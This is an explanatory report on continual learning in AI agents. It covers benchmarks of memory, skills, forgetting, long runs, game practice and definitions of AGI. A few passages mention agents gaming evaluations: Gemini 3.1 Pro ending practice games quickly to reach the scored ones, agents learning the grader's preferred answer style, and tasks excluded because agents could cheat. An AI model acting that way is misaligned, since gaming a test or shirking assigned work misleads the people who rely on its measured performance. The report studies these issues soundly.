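Qwen saved 0.29 on unseen tasks after training on one user's stream. With two users, each bringing 25 different tasks, it saved 0.40. With four users, it saved 0.39, but the training schedule seems to have limited this result. When the researchers trained a new adapter on all the examples from that run at once, it saved 0.46.

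Part of the gain came from learning to operate the harness. Untrained Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles in the prime-agent harness and 31 in a simple loop. In the harness, it often failed to write a reply that the software could read as an action, and those puzzles counted as failures. After training, it solved between 47 and 52, well above both untrained scores, so it had also become better at the puzzles.

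The choice of baseline still makes the saving look larger. In the unseen-task test, trained Qwen used 60.4 percent of the budget and its reset baseline in the harness used 84.7 percent, a saving of 0.29. Against the simple loop, which used about 74 percent, the saving would be roughly 0.18.

GLM solved about 94 percent of the unseen tasks in the same harness with its memory wiped. That was nearly twice trained Qwen's success rate, even though GLM had learned nothing from the stream. GLM is the better choice for a company that needs an agent for these puzzles, although Qwen's weight training gives the best evidence of learning in the experiment.

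### How far the results apply

The detailed results come from ARC-AGI-1, the easiest of the benchmark's three puzzle sets, and mostly from relatively small models. A more capable model might store a tested program for each task on its own. But early results on the next set, ARC-AGI-2, follow the same pattern. With guidance, Kimi K3.1 Pro saved 0.66 on familiar tasks and nothing measurable on unseen ones.

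Training Qwen's weights needed a stronger teacher whose reasoning the researchers could read. They also tried training Qwen without relying on imitation of GLM's full replies, either by rewarding it for solving puzzles or by having it learn from its own predictions after seeing GLM's move, but neither method worked reliably. The experiment shows that a small model can learn a better model's methods and use them on new puzzles, but not that it can discover such methods by itself.

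The agents that keep notes and the agents that update their weights also use unequal amounts of computation. Continual-ARC counts the feedback an agent uses but not its computing time, because there is no agreed way to compare a weight update with a long prompt. Training on one user's stream took 263 hours of H100 processor time, at an estimated cost of $1,182, plus $71 for GLM's replies. Those replies came to 21.3 million tokens, far more than fit in Qwen's context window. With the same money, the agents that keep notes could have made many more attempts or used a stronger model.

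Some of prime-agent's tools, including one for reviewing its notes, failed to load because of how the researchers set it up. The agent could still save notes by other means, and replaying some of the puzzles with the tools working made no clear difference. The harnesses' designers also intended them for ordinary work, where general advice may be more useful than in abstract puzzles.

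## Whether improvement lasts over long runs and task sequences

In Continual-ARC, the rule behind each task stayed the same and only the grids changed. In most jobs, though, new kinds of work arrive, tools change, and the agent's store of lessons gets larger and older. Researchers have tested whether an agent's gains last under these conditions, both over sequences of tasks and during long runs at a single task.

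### Learning over a series of related tasks

Asawa and colleagues designed Continual Learning Bench so that experience from earlier tasks should help with later ones. Its six domains are fixing bugs in one codebase, monitoring radio signals, estimating patient survival from clinical studies, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. Each domain has 12 to 120 tasks that share a hidden pattern, such as an opponent's bad habits at poker. Some patterns change partway through. For example, a migration renames tables and reformats columns halfway through the database questions.

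The table shows each system's normalized gain, which is the share of the possible improvement over a reset baseline that it achieved. "Full history" keeps all earlier tasks in the context window for as long as they fit. With "notepad", the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant. The cost is for one run through all six domains.

| System | Gain in the paper (%) | Gain on the leaderboard (%) | Cost |
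|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 24.1 | $30 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 24.1 | $39 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 22.4 | $18 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.9 | $18 |
| Full history, Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | $50 |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 18.2 | $32 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 7.7 | $63 |

The best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for ACE, which cost the most and gained little, but Mem0 did about as well as keeping the full history when both used the same model. Most margins of error are between 3 and 7 points, so the ranking of the top systems is unreliable.

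Learning also varied by task. Sonnet 4.6 with full history improved clearly at sales forecasting and radio monitoring, but hardly at all at poker, bug fixing or the clinical studies. When conditions changed, ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history did no better than their reset baselines on the first task, and gained only after they had feedback on the new conditions.

Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems in late November 2026, with no model newer than Opus 4.7. Anthropic's tests of newer Claude models, described earlier, covered only the database task.

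An agent that keeps its history may gain little more from writing skills. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 a sequence of 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. The tasks became harder and drew on recurring skills. After each task, the agent received feedback from the grader and could write or revise skills. The agents scored higher than the reset baseline in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field, by an average of 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1.

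The researchers then ran the two stronger models in three of the fields with the history and feedback but no skill library. The average score was 0.469 for the reset baseline, 0.585 with history alone and 0.582 with history and skills. Adding skills tended to help on tasks with one exact answer, but history alone was usually better on open-ended tasks, where a saved procedure may be too rigid. In an online discussion of *ContinualSkillBench*, one of the researchers said that retrieving records of past attempts had done worse in preliminary tests than keeping everything in the context window.

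Part of the gain may come from learning what style of answer the grader scores highly. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on short healthcare answers rose from 0.321 to 0.857, whether or not it kept skills. The averages also don't show whether the benefit grew or faded over the 100 tasks.

### When the kind of task changes

Lessons from one kind of work can interfere with another. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) counts both improving over time and avoiding such interference as part of continual learning. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), the AGENTCL benchmark uses controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks, and tests whether agents can combine what they learned from different tasks.

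Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, measured interference and forgetting directly. They gave Gemini 3.6 Flash four sequences of tasks, arranged in blocks of 50 that each covered one kind of work. The agent never learned where a block began or ended. After every block, the researchers froze the agent and tested it on new tasks of every kind in the sequence. They compared three ways of learning:

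- ReasoningBank stores lessons and retrieves the one from the most similar past task.
- GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the system prompt, which the model sees on every task.
- Meta-Harness has a coding agent edit the prompt, memory, skills and control code. It keeps an edit only if the edit improves results on the current kind of task.

The table shows average changes, in percentage points, from the agent's score before it learned anything. The last column combines two kinds of loss: drops below that starting score before the agent reached the block for a given type of task, and forgetting after that block.

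| Method | Just after learning each kind of task | At the end of the sequence | Losses from learning other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +3.3 | +2.5 | −1.9 |
| GEPA | +6.2 | +3.7 | −4.3 |
| Meta-Harness | +2.2 | +1.4 | −2.1 |

GEPA finished ahead because it learned the most, even though it also forgot the most. An agent that forgets some of what it learns can therefore be more useful than one that learns little. Many of the differences are only a few points on test sets of 50 tasks, so the study is stronger evidence about how agents forget than about which method is best.

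The worst forgetting happened when two kinds of task looked alike but needed opposite behavior. In one block of tasks, users left out information and the agent had to ask for it. In the next, users supplied everything and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. GEPA raised accuracy on the incomplete requests by 15.5 points. During the next block, it rewrote the prompt so that the agent would act without asking, and only 2.5 points of the gain remained. An instruction to ask only when something was missing would have suited both blocks.

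ReasoningBank doesn't rewrite its prompt, but it had the same problem. By the end, 52 percent of the incomplete requests retrieved a lesson from the block where asking was wrong, and its gain on those requests fell from 12.5 to 4.5 points. The search compares wording, and the two kinds of request were worded almost identically.

GEPA also lost lessons by shortening its prompt. In one sequence, when the work changed from databases to other tools, it condensed seven sections of database advice into a single section less than a third as long. A 4-point gain on questions about a Formula 1 database had disappeared by the end of the sequence. In another sequence, it added new sections, left the old ones unchanged, and forgot nothing. It had not been instructed to condense old sections or to keep them.

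### Forgetting without any change to the model

An agent can get worse at a task even if its weights and memory stay the same. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests this by adding tools, skills or specialist helper agents to the agent's harness in stages, starting with those that tasks need most often. In one mode, the agent keeps no memory between tasks. The benchmark retests the agent on earlier tasks as the harness grows and measures the change in performance as backward transfer.

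In the worst case, adding helper agents gave a backward transfer of −34.7 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks. Extra tools give the model more actions to choose from, extra skills make the right one harder to find, and helper agents mean it must also decide what to delegate. If the sales company added a forecasting tool whose description resembled its revenue tool's, the agent might start using forecasts to answer questions about last March.

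"Forgetting" is a loose word for this, since the model could presumably still do the old tasks if someone removed the additions, but the effect on users is the same. Memory didn't reliably fix the problem either. On Agents' Last Exam, most of the methods that let agents learn as the harness grew scored close to or below the agent without memory. Methods that protected old abilities often made the agent worse at using the additions.

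### Memory that gets worse with rewriting

An agent can also damage its memory by updating it, even when the tasks stay the same. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that turn their experience into written lessons and keep revising them. On ScienceWorld, a set of science experiments in a text simulation, scores peaked at about update step 20 and then declined through step 100. On WebShop, a simulated store, agents succeeded 64 percent of the time with lessons from 8 examples but 20 percent of the time with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory.

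One test used 19 ARC puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved without memory. The model received the correct solutions and updated its lessons after each puzzle. After repeated rounds, it solved only about 54 percent of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle.

When researchers retest a model on puzzles it has just solved, some drop in its score is likely because some of those successes were lucky. Luck is a less likely explanation for the drop in a larger repeat of the experiment. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of updates and 38.5 percent after ten.

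The researchers also let a coding agent manage its memory as it liked, including deleting entries. The figures are percentages of ARC puzzles solved.

| Model | No memory | At its best | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Measuring the decline from the peak of an uneven curve exaggerates it, but three of the four models ended up performing no better than they did without memory.

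To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues limited what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. With free rewriting, it solved 43.2 percent of the puzzles. It solved 50.0 percent when it could only add entries, and 64.0 percent when it could add and delete entries but not edit them. When it could only add entries and couldn't see the old entries while writing, it solved 70.0 percent, so earlier lessons had been distorting later ones. Keeping the raw records and writing no lessons gave the best result, 76.6 percent.

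The faulty lessons often combined experiences that didn't belong together or left out the conditions for applying a rule. In one WebShop memory, a single entry kept the agent clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something. Deleting that entry raised the success rate.

Raw records aren't always better. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74 percent of tasks with ACE's playbook and at most 70 percent with records of past attempts. The records also keep growing, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need to compress them. They advise keeping the originals and writing general lessons only occasionally, not after every task.

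### Long runs at a single task

Results are more favorable when agents work on one task for many hours. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) tested agents on 134 tasks in areas such as scientific research, software, mathematical proof and games. The tasks took human experts an average of 57 hours each. Agents could test their work locally and submit it to a hidden judge, which returned a score or comments. Five models each attempted every task three times, with 12 hours per attempt. The table shows the average of the best scores, out of 100, that they had reached by each time point.

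| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

These averages closely follow a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

*S*(*t*) = *C* / (1 + (*h*/*t*)^β)

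*S*(*t*) is the score after time *t*, *C* is the ceiling the curve approaches, *h* is the time to reach half of *C*, and β sets how steep the curve is. The same form fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours also predicted the rest of the 12-hour run to within about a point.

Rearranging the formula shows how the gains slow down:

*S*/(*C* − *S*) = (*t*/*h*)^β

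The left side is the ratio of points gained to points still available. Each doubling of the time multiplies it by 2^β. Suppose the ceiling is 60, β is 1, and the agent reaches half the ceiling in one hour. The score is then 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and 53.3 after eight. The second hour adds 10 points, while the last four hours add about 5. The score keeps rising, but each point takes longer than the one before. The ceiling applies only to the test conditions, so a better model or more useful feedback could raise it.

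The researchers explain the curve by treating a task as a network of parts, where solving one part makes its neighbors easier to solve. If *x* is the share already solved, the rate of progress depends on *x*(1 − *x*), so progress is slow at first, when there is little to build on, and again at the end, when little remains. They measure progress against the logarithm of time because they assume that harder parts require the agent to search many times more possibilities.

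The close fit doesn't confirm this explanation, because other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39. The curve is smooth only as an average, since progress on a single task often stalls for hours and then jumps. *Avalon-M1* (2026) used the same formula for runs on 49 of the tasks, after excluding tasks that were faulty or let agents cheat.

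An agent's best score can rise just because it gets more chances. ByteDance Seed checked this on 17 tasks by comparing one continuous 12-hour run of Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate 2-hour runs. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate runs 36.1, so extra chances don't explain all the progress. But the continuous agent also kept its unfinished work, so some of its lead could come from having a half-built program to continue rather than from learning how to build one.

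Newer models improve faster during a run. On 18 tasks where models made similar first attempts, the points gained in two hours doubled about every three months between September 2025 and April 2026. The gain reflects ability as well as learning, because a better programmer also makes more progress in two hours.

### Progress on one task and progress across tasks

EdgeBench can't show whether an agent forgets, because it records the agent's best score so far, which never falls. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent tried to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its score noticeably, but it kept those improvements, and its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. The other submissions took time but didn't lower its score, whereas in a sequence of separate jobs, an unsuccessful experiment may mean that the agent fails a job.

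The agent also had only one goal throughout, so it could keep any adjustment that brought its signal closer to the published one, even if the adjustment would be useless for other data. A steep EdgeBench curve therefore doesn't show that the agent would do better on the next task.

*AhaBench* (2026) tests that step more directly by giving the same test to agents with different earlier experience. In one part, a person teaches the agent a computation, and the agent then has to apply it to new inputs. The researchers conclude that solving a task, even from a worked example, doesn't make current agents better at the next one.

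### Which gains last

A stronger model often makes better use of its experience. In ContinualSkillBench, GPT-5.3-Codex built a compact skill library and used it often, while the older GPT-4o wrote more skills and used them less. But Opus 4.7, which had the highest average score without experience, improved the least. Training on sequences of tasks may help more directly. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports experiments by Froger and colleagues in which agents became less reliable when nothing was reset between tasks. Reinforcement learning on whole sequences made them more reliable.

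Frequent and detailed feedback helps too. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) used EdgeBench's games, which give the agent many episodes to learn from. One agent spent 12 hours refining its play. Another did the same but also revised its harness at least every two hours, and it did 13.3 percent better with Opus 4.8 and 8.5 percent better with GPT-5.4. But good feedback isn't enough by itself. GPT-5.4's lessons about ARC puzzles became worse even though it had the correct solutions.

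Similar tasks give an agent more chances both to reuse a lesson and to apply the wrong one. For this reason, *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested an agent that stored tested skills separately for each family of code-repair tasks. Over 27 sequences, this agent scored on average 0.063 higher than one with a single shared memory and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory, so sharing one memory was slightly worse than not learning. Separate stores work only if the agent can tell the families apart, which was difficult with Chen and colleagues' nearly identical requests.

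The store also needs protection against bad updates. When Chen and colleagues removed Meta-Harness's test for new edits, learning other tasks lowered its scores by 5.5 points instead of 0.5 in the sequence with conflicting requests. The test rejected at least half of the edits in that sequence, so Meta-Harness avoided forgetting partly by learning less. The test also covered only the current kind of task, and a more complete one would rerun older tasks before accepting an edit. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that successive improvements built on one another only when the process included controls against losing what already worked.

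## Learning unfamiliar games through practice

Games are a convenient way to test whether practice helps because an agent can play the same game many times and get a score each time. Famous games are less suitable because an agent may already have learned about them from online guides. Guides to *Pokémon Red*, for example, are widely available, so an agent that progresses through the game may be recalling advice as well as learning.

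A model has much less to recall when a game is obscure or was invented for the test. People can also play the game under similar conditions, so testers can compare how much they and the model improve with the same practice. Prior knowledge still helps a little, since a model trained on text about other card games will probably play a new one better than at random.

### A board game played ten times

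Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a benchmark built on a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, chose the game partly because it consists almost entirely of cards and text, so a model with poor vision can still play it.

The test covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced player two to four hours. It has 21 objectives, including missions, rewards and notable events, which the agent has to discover for itself.

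The hardest part of the game is managing fatigue. Players start by building a 24-card deck. Creatures and obstacles cause fatigue, which removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The deck is therefore the player's health, remaining time and supply of cards. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) compares how well different players control fatigue.

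| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Human expert | 0.6 | 15 |

The two models got about half as many rounds as the expert, and so had far fewer chances to complete objectives.

In the current version of the test, an agent plays ten times. The first eight playthroughs are for practice, and the score is the better of the last two. The agent knows this from the start. It can consult the rulebook, the map and a card lookup tool, and write notes. Each playthrough is long enough to trigger compaction several times, so a lesson lasts only if the agent writes it down or the compaction summary includes it.

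### No improvement at first

When Epoch AI launched the benchmark on 1 July 2026, no model improved with practice. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each played up to 30 times, and their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the expert's 20 out of 21. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started with higher scores.

One reason was that the agents explored too little. The strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest, and the main choices alone allow 32 types of deck, yet every model used a single type in at least half of its practice games. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as the older Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended four practice games as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted. Good notes can't make up for too little exploration, because an agent learns nothing about a deck it never plays. Models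 also settled on an option too early in the bandit experiments.

The models also had trouble using good advice. When the researchers gave them a strategy guide by an experienced player, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, so part of the problem was that the first guide left too much to work out. In informal trials, code execution, Claude Code and Codex made no significant difference.

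### Separating practice from skill

In late July, Epoch AI added a more direct measure of learning:

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs in a long run − best playthrough in a run of only two

In the short run, the agent tries to score as high as possible immediately. If it completes 8 objectives in that run and 13 after eight practice games, its learning score is 5. Both figures are the better of two attempts, so the benefit of a second chance to get lucky should roughly cancel out. This is close to comparing the agent with a reset baseline, but the agent can still learn from its first game in the short run before playing the second, so the learning score leaves out some early learning.

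Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, reviewed the original version for Epoch AI and praised it as a game but was more critical of it as a test of continual learning. The agents left contradictions in their notes and wrote down anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditors suggested making agents reorganize their notes regularly and warning them before compaction.

Epoch AI declined both suggestions because it wants to measure how well a model manages its own notes over a long task. That aim is reasonable, but it means a low score doesn't show that an agent can't learn. An agent might learn more with better prompts or a consolidation step, and Epoch AI accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that agents could learn.

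The compaction setting alone can make a large difference. When compaction began at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of the context window, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Each difference equals between two and three of the 21 objectives, about as much as several models later gained from practice.

### The first models to improve

GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than earlier models before any model had shown a large gain from practice. According to a summary on Epoch AI's page for Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's researchers, Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card that let it avoid much of the difficulty of travel and fatigue. Earlier models had used the card without taking full advantage of it.

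Epoch AI removed the card from the test in September. The change is debatable, since finding the strongest strategy is one purpose of practice, and the best human player in its study had used the same card. But an agent that has found such a trick can repeat it without learning to manage the rest of the game. The researchers also found that the ban made no significant difference to the scores of several other leading models.

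By October, some models were gaining from practice. In one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after ten playthroughs than after two, and other leading models gained two or three. At the time of the July audit, learning scores were negative or too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The researchers had seen more capable models take better notes, which probably explains part of the change.

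In late 2026, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5 is not among them, perhaps because its five-objective gain came in only one setting. The result overturns the July finding that leading models don't improve at this game with practice.

The human comparison comes from a study Epoch AI ran between 15 July and 15 August 2026. It recruited 15 people, two of whom dropped out. Participants played the same digital version through a text interface for up to 60 hours. They earned $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores. As with the agents, only their last two games counted, but they could stop before the tenth game.

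Epoch AI calculates human learning differently, because a person who has played the game can't start again without that experience. It subtracts the best score in a person's first two games from the best in their last two. The participants knew that their early games didn't count, so they may have tried less hard to score in them, which would exaggerate their improvement. But their records showed no sign of this. Some had also played Earthborne Rangers before, so they had less to learn. The comparison "almost as much as humans" is rough because it relies on only 13 people and measures learning in two different ways.

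The test also measures improvement at only one game and doesn't show whether notes on Earthborne Rangers would help with a different card game. The agents practise the same five days that they play in the test, so their gains are memorization in the sense used earlier, even though they can't replay a fixed list of moves.

Models can also get much better at a game without learning from practice. Chen (2026) reports in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* that leading models could barely win the card game a few months earlier. They now win more than 90 percent of games at its easiest setting and up to 20 percent at its hardest. Those gains came from newer models, whereas a learning score compares the same model before and after practice.

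### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over a shorter period, within a single game. The series began with the ARC grid puzzles, but in this third benchmark the agent takes turns in an abstract game with no instructions. An action might move a block or change a color, and the agent has to try it to find out. It also has to work out what counts as winning.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides learning an unfamiliar game into exploring, building a model of the game, setting a goal, and planning how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, designs the games to require only basic knowledge that people generally share. It also tests the games on people, who can solve all of them.

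The score, called relative human action efficiency, depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. An agent that tries every possible move might eventually finish a game, but the wasted actions would lower its score. Each game has several levels, so a rule discovered on an early level can save actions later.

Anyone can play the games in the public set, including people who build agents. A score on that set is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can handle an unfamiliar game than a score on the semi-private set, which ARC Prize does not publish and uses to check scores. Testing a commercial model on the semi-private set still means sending the games to the company that runs the model.

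ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set with two harnesses and published the results on 3 September 2026. With the Standard harness, the model decides what to write down and keeps those notes throughout a game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, in a form that testers can't read, and compacts the record when it gets long. The table shows scores in percent and the cost of each test.

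| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, were each a record for the harness used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement highlights only the higher score. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

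More reasoning raised the score with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, possibly because Astra has to reconstruct ideas missing from its notes and more reasoning helps it do so. More reasoning also lowered the cost, because Astra finished games in fewer actions and so made fewer calls to the model.

### NVIDIA's AVO

In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported an even larger gain with an agent system called Agentic Variation Operators (AVO). Claude Opus 5's score rose from a baseline of 30 percent to 100 percent with AVO, completing all 183 levels of the 25 public games. AVO used 12 percent fewer actions than another system, VISTA.

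AVO is a general coding agent that NVIDIA first used to speed up programs for its own chips. It inspects its current work, plans a change, makes it and checks the result, while a memory stores what it has learned. A supervisor monitors the run and can step in if progress stalls. In the chip work, AVO explored more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions of a program. The best version ran up to 10.5 percent faster than FlashAttention-4, an established program for the same job. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA kept the same agent and changed the tools and scoring that connected it to the task.

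NVIDIA concludes that the design of the whole system, not just the model, can produce performance at this level. The result broadly supports this, since the model's weights didn't change. But the increase in score reliably measures AVO's contribution only if both scores come from the same games. If the baseline came from a harder set, the increase would overstate that contribution.

### What a jump from a new harness shows

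A better harness can raise a model's score even if the model learns nothing between levels, as it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro in Lenton and colleagues' puzzle games. AVO's tools and supervisor could also raise Opus 5's score this way, by letting it test an idea in code or abandon a plan that wasn't working.

The jump could also come from learning during the game. Astra's results are better evidence of this, because both tests used the same model and games, and the main change was how much information it kept between requests. That change raised its score by 36 to 60 points at the same level of effort. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned its observations into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game. An agent that loses part of this has to use actions or reasoning to recover it.

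Even so, part of Astra's gain may come from keeping unfinished plans rather than remembering the rules. Wiping the agent's memory between levels but not within them would help separate the two effects.

Preparation is the hardest explanation to rule out for AVO's performance. Because the games are public, a developer can watch an agent fail, adjust its tools or prompts, and run it again. If an agent also keeps its notes from one play of a game to the next, its final run may use a solution it already knows, and the low number of actions is then weak evidence of how quickly it learned. Starting every game without saved notes would prevent this, and a run on the semi-private set would show whether the design works on games its builders haven't seen.

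This objection applies less to Astra's high score because it came from unpublished games. OpenAI could still have prepared the model by training it on many similar games, which would have taught it how to explore a new one. But the model would then have a real ability to handle unfamiliar rules, at least within this style of game.

An agent that learns within a game may not learn from one playthrough to the next. Astra got a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, yet Ou doesn't list it among the first models to improve substantially through practice at the board game Earthborne Rangers. The two games differ in many ways, but memory is one likely reason for the difference in results. In ARC-AGI-3, the Provider Adapter preserved Astra's reasoning, whereas in Earthborne Rangers, an agent has to decide during one long playthrough what it will need to know in the next.

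## What definitions of general intelligence say about learning

Whether an agent's improvement at a game or an office job counts as progress toward AGI depends on the definition of AGI. Toner, who writes about AI policy, notes that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. AI systems are far better at some things than others, so they could meet one definition years before another.

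Some early descriptions of AGI included learning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes a 2007 book that describes AGI systems as able to, among other things, learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were created. Later definitions vary widely in how much weight they give this ability.

To compare these definitions, suppose an office agent prepares revenue reports, invoices and expense claims every month. It makes mistakes in 20 percent of them at first, and in 10 percent after three months of keeping notes. On a new kind of task, such as checking a lease, it makes as many mistakes as it would with its memory wiped, and it needs as many corrections to improve. The agent has memorized, in the sense used earlier, but has not generalized.

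### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the ARC puzzles, Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by this definition.

As Chollet puts it, "High skill is not high intelligence". A developer can give a system high skill at a task by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. A chess program can beat every living player and still be unable to learn another game.

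In simplified form, each task contributes this amount to a system's intelligence:

(skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over many possible courses of practice and all the tasks in the scope, and gives more weight to tasks that people value more. Priors are the part of the solution that the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during practice. A system that needs to see the same information many times accumulates more experience, which lowers its score.

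Generalization difficulty measures how far the simplest solution that worked in practice falls short in the test. Suppose a learner sees that 0.15 belongs to a group and −0.75 doesn't. "Positive numbers belong" fits both examples, but fails if −0.1 turns out to belong as well. Chollet measures the shortfall by the length of computer programs. If *H* is the length of the shortest program that produces something, then

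generalization difficulty = *H*(test solution, given the practice solution and the initial system) / *H*(test solution)

The result is 0 if the practice solution already works in the test, and approaches 1 if nearly all of the test solution is new.

Suppose two agents both reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both have priors of 0.2. One needs 0.1 units of experience and the other needs 0.7. The first scores (0.9 × 0.5)/(0.2 + 0.1) = 1.5 and the second scores (0.9 × 0.5)/(0.2 + 0.7) = 0.5. By this formula, the first is three times as intelligent on this task, although they are equally skilled. No general method can find the shortest program, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for calculating a score. ARC-AGI-3's action-based score applies a related idea.

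The office agent gets little credit under this definition. April's revenue report needs almost the same procedure as March's, so its generalization difficulty is close to zero, and the report adds almost nothing to the agent's intelligence. Chollet also separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. The notes are part of what the agent produced, and it wrote them using an ability to learn that it already had on its first day. A lease still takes as many corrections as before, so that ability hasn't grown.

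Chollet treats generality as a spectrum, with no set point at which a system becomes AGI, and considers even human intelligence specialized. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) also questions whether humans are general, and proposes adaptable intelligence as a better goal than AGI.

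*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Someone who took decades to master a subject may still reason about it brilliantly. Chollet allows for this, since he presents his definition as useful but not as the only valid one.

### Levels of performance and generality

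*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of adults with the relevant skill, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system must reach a given level on most cognitive tasks to get that rating. In 2023, ChatGPT counted as Emerging AGI.

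Morris and colleagues class learning new skills as a metacognitive ability, along with knowing when to ask for help. They call such abilities "key prerequisites for systems to achieve generality", because developers can't prepare a system for every possible use. But they leave open whether a system has to pass metacognitive tests to reach a particular level, so it is unclear how they would rate a system that did everything well except learn new skills.

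If the office agent halved its mistakes, it could move up a level at reports and invoices, perhaps from Emerging to Competent. Its general rating would stay the same, because that depends on how well it does at most cognitive tasks. Its use of notes wouldn't count against it, since the levels measure what a system can do, not how it does it.

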